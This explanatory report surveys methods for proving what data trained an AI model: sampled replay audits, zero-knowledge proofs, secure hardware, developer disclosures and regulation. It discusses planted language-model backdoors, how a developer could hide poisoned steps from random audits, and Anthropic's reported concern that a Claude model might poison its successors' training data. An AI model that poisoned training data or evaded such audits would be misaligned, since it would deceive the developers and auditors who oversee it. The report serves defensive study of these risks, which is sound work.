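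The developer will therefore want to pack the poisoned documents into as few training steps as possible. Packing makes each document less effective, but Souly and colleagues still planted a language-switching backdoor with four batches made up entirely of poisoned documents. A checker who replays a random 1% of steps would catch at least one of four such steps only 4% of the time. To catch one 95% of the time, the checker would have to replay 53% of all steps, which saves less than half the computation of repeating the whole run.

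The rule against abandoned runs matters for the same reason. Liu and Sharma estimate that a cheating developer would need about 100 full training runs for one to pass the checks. By the formula above, a developer hiding 250 steps would pass in about one run in 12, and one hiding four steps would nearly always pass on the first attempt.

The formula also gives a higher chance of detection than Liu and Sharma prove. A replay compares the fingerprint, the optimiser's state and one randomly chosen weight. An attacker could compute the honest step and then change the weights in a way that leaves the fingerprint and the optimiser's state intact, so that only the check of the single weight could reveal it. If the change affects half of the weights, the guaranteed chance of catching it falls to 0.5% per step, or 71% over 250 steps, and it is lower still if fewer weights are affected. Liu and Sharma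 tried to build such a change for a 100-million-parameter model, and the fingerprint caught every attempt. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one attack on a small model.

Auditors might catch more manipulation if they target the steps they replay instead of choosing them at random. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a client pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company seals a record of every step, including the loss and the size of each update, before it learns which steps the auditor will replay. The auditor then favours steps that look unusual. In records from a 7-billion-parameter model, 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate looked unusual, but only 1 of 15 steps with a skipped update did.

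The time saved by guided audits depended on the type of manipulation. The researchers calculated how many steps an auditor would have to check for a 90% chance of picking a bad one, then timed audits of that size on a smaller model. Guided audits took 49% and 67% less time than random ones when learning rates had been altered, but 38% more when updates had been skipped. A few batches of poisoned text that reads like ordinary text might leave as little trace as skipped updates. The company being audited also supplies the figures that guide the search.

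### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for training. The developer first publishes a commitment to a dataset. This is a fingerprint that fixes the data without showing them. The developer then proves that it trained the model correctly on that dataset, and the checker learns nothing more about the data or the weights.

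To build such a proof, the developer writes each training step as a huge set of equations and shows that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Much of the work is checking long sums, since every entry in a product of two matrices is a sum. A method called sumcheck does this in rounds. Each round uses a random challenge from the checker and halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A false total has a negligible chance of passing. If the proof covers every step, hiding one undeclared step is as hard as hiding a thousand.

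The difficulty is the amount of computing power and memory the developer needs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that these proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are not designed for, and must account for every intermediate value. Proving one step of light fine-tuning for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on one processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

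*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training, on networks with tens of millions of parameters. VeriLoRA, a more recent system, works on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for LoRA fine-tuning, which changes just a small set of added parameters. According to the review by Xia and colleagues, each training step takes two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as it takes to run.

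*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), which also uses LoRA, reports that proving each training step took 17 to 31 seconds and that a laptop can check the final proof in under 200 milliseconds. The main training set had 200,000 examples in batches of 64, or 3,125 steps, so proving them one after another would take about 15 to 27 hours, which is practical for a single round of fine-tuning. But the review lists the model's size as not reported, so we can't tell whether the system is faster than VeriLoRA or just had less to prove. The whole-number arithmetic made the model's predictions slightly worse, raising perplexity by 2% to 3%.

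Balan and colleagues name two systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that reduce the computation needed by proving only a random sample of training steps. As with replaying a sample of steps, a developer who cheats in only a few will probably escape detection. Balan and colleagues also note that these proofs generally don't hide the training method, because the checker needs to know which procedure the proof is about. Many developers regard their training methods as trade secrets.

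For the largest models there is so far only a design, which Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026). The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and model architecture before training, then publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices installed by the auditor would record the traffic between computers, so the developer couldn't invent a training run. The auditor would then pick steps at random for the developer to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away.

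Most of that overhead comes from forcing the processors to give bit-for-bit repeatable results. This part of the estimate is based on tests with a 7-billion-parameter model and eight processors, and the rest is untested. The design also relies on sampling, so it would have the same difficulty detecting a handful of hidden steps.

### Secure hardware

Atlas, Spoczynski and colleagues' prototype, avoids most of this overhead by running each step in a trusted execution environment, which signs a statement identifying the software it ran. Akgül and colleagues found that using such an environment for the part of their system that selects data and enforces settings added 3% to 6% to the running time. But the checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the environment's design, because a flaw in either could let a developer sign false statements.

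That trust is hardest to establish between rival countries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a handful of companies own the designs of these chips, and estimate that new verification chips would take six to ten years. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes recording network traffic and rerunning random samples on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

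| Method | Largest model tested (parameters) | Cost | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.3% of training, plus replays | Tests with no proof behind them |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | An obfuscated program on the developer's machine |
| Xia and colleagues, *ReplayAudit* | 14 billion for replay alone, 7 billion for a full audit; LoRA only | Depends on the number of replays | Repeatable arithmetic, and a random choice made after sealing |
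| VeriLoRA | 13 billion, LoRA only | About 1,000 times the normal step | Cryptography, and equations that describe the training correctly |
| Akgül and colleagues | Not reported, LoRA only | 17 to 31 seconds per step | The same as for VeriLoRA |
| Spoczynski and colleagues | Small models | Less than 8% more time | The chip maker, the log's operator and whoever checks the records |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None yet | 2% to 10% more (estimate) | Cryptography and the auditor's network devices |

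No method in the table has covered the full pretraining of a commercial-size model. The systems tested on the largest models prove only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged. A backdoor already in those weights would remain, and the proof would still be valid.

### Poison in the declared data

All of these methods start from the declared dataset. If someone poisoned it before the developer declared it, honest training on the poisoned data produces a valid proof. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from what *ReplayAudit* is meant to catch. If the declared dataset included the contractor's 5,000 misleading answers about immigration, even the strictest zero-knowledge proof would be valid, because the model did train on all of them.

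Better cryptography can't fix this, because the problem is in the content of the data. Similarly, a trusted computer can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

A proof of training data makes inspecting the data more informative. Without one, an auditor who reads a dataset can't know whether the model also trained on something else. With a proof, the auditor's search at least covers all the data the model trained on. The methods are therefore most useful against a developer, or an insider who controls the training run, who would otherwise show the auditor a clean dataset and train on a different one. They do little against outsiders who plant text on the web, because the developer will unknowingly declare that text.

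Akgül and colleagues go slightly further by proving limits on the kinds of data used in training. Each example carries a tag, such as "medical" or "safety", and the proof confirms that no tag exceeded its quota. A developer could use the same mechanism to cap the share of examples from any one supplier, which would limit the damage one dishonest contractor could do. The cap would depend on accurate tags, so a contractor who supplied data under several names could evade it.

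### Data made during training

Reinforcement learning is harder to cover because most of its data, the model's own answers and their scores, don't exist when training starts. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it, since a developer can't compute a seed from data it doesn't have yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave reinforcement learning for later work. A proof that stopped before this stage would not cover much of the training that shapes a commercial assistant.

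A developer could still declare the tasks, the scoring rules, the reward model and the random seeds in advance. A checker could then replay a training step by having the model generate its answers again. This might work for mathematics problems, because the same model with the same seed should produce the same answers on hardware that gives repeatable results. It is much harder for an agent that browses websites or uses other people's software, which may have changed by the time of the replay. The developer would have to record every response from those sites and programs, and the checker would have to trust the recording.

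Proofs that a given model wrote a given answer may help. The review by Xia and colleagues cites one system that proves at most 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, which is far too slow for the volume of text that reinforcement learning produces. But it also lists a figure from the company Attestable of 53 tokens a second on a single processor for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a random sample of the answers looks feasible.

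Even a complete proof of this stage would not test the scoring rules themselves. A reward model trained on flipped preference labels would still score every answer as declared, and the proof would still show that the developer had used those scores correctly.

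## What developers disclose and what laws and guidance ask for

No leading developer can yet prove to outsiders what data went into a commercial model, because the methods for doing so work only on small models or on fine-tuning. Outsiders therefore depend on what developers disclose, which is mostly prose description that they have to take on trust. A signed attestation is stronger because it ties a named signer to one exact file. A check by an outsider who sees the data or the records is stronger still, but very rare.

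### What developers describe

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data in one paragraph, as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. Anthropic writes that it removes duplicates, filters with classifiers and conducts "due diligence" on the data, but doesn't explain what this diligence involves. A paragraph on crowd workers covers their pay and working conditions, but not how anyone screens them or checks their ratings. Neither paragraph mentions poisoning or who inside the company can change training files.

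OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) and Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) describe training data in similarly general terms. Both list kinds of sources, such as web pages, data from other companies and data from users, and mention filtering for quality and safety.

Anthropic discloses more in its risk reports, which consider whether a Claude model might poison the training data of its successors. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it runs a limited set of automatic filters over "much, but not all" of its training data and regularly spot-checks the data by hand. It expected these checks to catch most attempts to add egregiously harmful fine-tuning data or large amounts of suspicious text. It said they were not enough to rule out poisoning, but rated them a moderate safeguard.

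Two months later, in an update on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the same filters and spot checks and rated them weak, even combined with monitoring. It said reviews are usually less strict for data used to train its monitoring models, and are unlikely to catch someone who alters a small part of a dataset after filtering. It also expected backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be especially hard to find by testing the model. These disclosures are useful, but readers still can't tell which data the filters skip, and Anthropic redacted some of the detail as intellectual property.

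Contractor vetting came up in a third report, in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms over eleven months without the usual biological safeguards. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled would-be weapon makers it plans for. A few contractors also exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work.

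Anthropic was concerned about what these people could learn from its models, and The Next Web mentions no tampering with training data. But contractors like these also rate answers, and a vendor that can't screen out someone seeking a weapon would probably also miss someone who wants to slant ratings.

Anthropic looked for misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period, across about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. A developer could similarly search old ratings for a political slant if it had kept them and knew who made each one.

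The August report also includes a review by a Claude model with access to internal documents. According to The Next Web, one of the review's criticisms was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some test material had leaked in. This was a failure of completeness that involved no attacker.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. But *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request a review, had not done so for the August report. Even so, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

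### Scores for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages aren't closely comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and some of the rest had become stricter. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computation it used for training.

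Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95 overall, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the latter two shared no information about their data. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models, including the data.

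A high score would be weak evidence that nobody had manipulated the data. Twenty of the indicators concern data, but none covers checks for poisoning or control over who can alter files. Companies earn points for naming their five largest sources of each kind, but an attacker who plants 250 documents can use a smaller source. Answers can also be very general. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, lists the company's data sources as crawling, its own products, licences, human annotators and models.

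A few of the indicators are closer to what an investigator would need. One covers the instructions developers give to people who write data, which could reveal intent. Another covers whether any third party has direct access to the data, and a third covers whether the description is detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the dataset.

The index also shows that a company can publish a model's weights without being open about how it built the model. Of the five companies whose main models anyone can download, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

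### Models with open data

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, also publishes the data from every stage of training its OLMo models, along with the code and checkpoints saved during training. The largest version of Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters. Its pretraining text comes from Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues used this corpus to estimate how many planted comments would survive filtering, which was possible only because Ai2 had published its filters. A tool called OlmoTrace finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word.

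With this material, outsiders can hash the files, see which websites the text came from, rerun the filters and search for known propaganda. They can also partly test whether the released data is complete, by replaying training between two published checkpoints or applying the memorization tests of Choi and colleagues. Intent is harder to judge. OlmoTrace can find the source of a copied sentence, but a slant the model learned from thousands of differently worded documents may leave no matching passage.

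Attackers can use the same files to test a text against the filters before planting it and to see which websites' pages ended up in the corpus. Knowing which pages survive is probably more useful to them than having the filters, because whether the comments that Graf and colleagues planted survived depended mainly on the page.

### What the rules reach

The EU's AI Act requires companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, a developer names its main public datasets, the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of text, and any models on the market that it used to generate synthetic training data. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It would not reveal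 a comment planted on a newspaper's website, or most of the copies of Chinese state media articles that Waight and colleagues found on unofficial sites.

Developers must also prepare technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can demand. It covers where the data came from, how developers filtered it and how they checked for unsuitable sources. The documentation gives the regulator more detail than the public gets, but developers still write it themselves. Most open-source models are exempt.

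The Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate training data. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The provision covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties", so it doesn't apply to a developer that slants its own data.

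A voluntary EU code of practice comes closer to addressing the insider problem. For the most capable models, its protections against insiders include background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights and checks of training data for signs of tampering. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than others, but mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models.

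California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners, the approximate size, any cleaning or modification and its purpose, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own and doesn't require anyone to check the summary.

Official guidance recommends stronger evidence than either law requires, but it is voluntary. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*. *AI Data Security* discusses the expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits that Carlini and colleagues studied, and recommends hashes, digital signatures and a signed, append-only record of the data. It also suggests that buyers require suppliers to certify that their data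 and models are free of known compromised data, though a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data could honestly certify this.

In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published a guide to developing generative AI securely (SP 800-218A). It recommends analysing data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training, tracking provenance where it is known, and recording which data have unknown provenance. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with one version for developers.

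The White House accord could lead to outside checks soonest. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary accord in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the six have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the audits must cover. If the standards include training data, an auditor could examine who can edit files, who approves changes and whether files still match their stored hashes.

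| Measure | Binding? | Kind of evidence | Checks it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | Yes | Public description | Origin, in outline |
| EU technical documentation | Yes | Description for a regulator | Origin |
| EU provision on data poisoning | Yes, from December 2027 | Mostly the provider's own assessment | Identity, some of intent |
| California's AB 2013 | Yes | Public description | Origin, in outline |
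| *AI Data Security* | No | Hashes, signatures, suppliers' certificates | Identity, origin |
| NIST's 2024 guide | No | The developer's own analysis | Origin, some of intent |
| White House accord | No | Audit by an outside firm | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |

None of the laws or guidance in the table requires a developer to prove that the training run used only the data it declared, so a developer could comply with all of them and still train on an undeclared file.

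### Proposals for doing more

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four measures to the US government. The most informative would be exercises in which hired attackers try to corrupt a developer's models. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the systems, and private security firms would try to poison isolated copies of the training process. The firms would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose some of that access and knowledge in each later round, to show how much protection a developer needs before its staff reliably catch the attack. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts.

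Such exercises would measure how often a developer catches poison it hasn't been told about, a figure missing from the disclosures above. However, Banerjee and Aarne want the results classified and only anonymised lessons shared among the companies, so customers would not learn how a particular developer did. They are also unsure how to test pretraining attacks, because later training may remove the poison.

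They also want NIST to write voluntary standards with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against about ten professionals with up to $1 million, the next against about 100 people with up to $10 million, and the highest against 1,000 people working for years with close to $1 billion. The standards would cover provenance records, insider monitoring, approval of changes by several people, and ways to prove that a developer trained a model on its published principles. Such proof would address the possibility of a second, secret set of principles, but no existing method can provide it for a commercial model.

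A third proposal is a centre where developers and security agencies exchange warnings, with legal protection so that rivals can discuss poisoning attacks without breaching competition law. This would help against dishonest contractors, because one data supplier often serves several developers. A fourth proposal is for government research agencies to recruit three programme managers to work on detecting corrupted models, securing infrastructure, and safely using models that may be corrupted.

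### Objections

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that security measures cost money and slow researchers down, and warn that a full record of training would be too large to store easily. Saving a 405-billion-parameter model after each of a million training steps, at two bytes per parameter, would take about 810,000 terabytes. Hashes of the same snapshots would take about 32 megabytes, but an auditor can't reconstruct a model from its hash. The practical compromise is to hash the model at every step and save only some of the snapshots.

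Developers also regard their data as a trade secret. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal valuable information about its datasets. Disclosure can also help attackers, so Banerjee and Aarne want filters kept secret. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that broad access to AI systems can conflict with security.

Both are good reasons not to publish everything, but much weaker reasons to refuse a confidential inspection in which only hashes are made public. But the auditor would normally have to work on the developer's premises, because giving outsiders access to datasets while protecting privacy is another open problem that Reuel and colleagues list.

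Confidential inspections do less to address copyright concerns. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and a complete list of sources would help other authors decide whether to sue. Publishing the text itself could infringe copyright again. Courts can also order developers to hand over unpublished records, which gives developers worried about lawsuits a reason not to keep detailed ones. Legislators could reduce this conflict by limiting how litigants may use records kept for security audits, but authors would reasonably object to a rule that hid evidence of copying.
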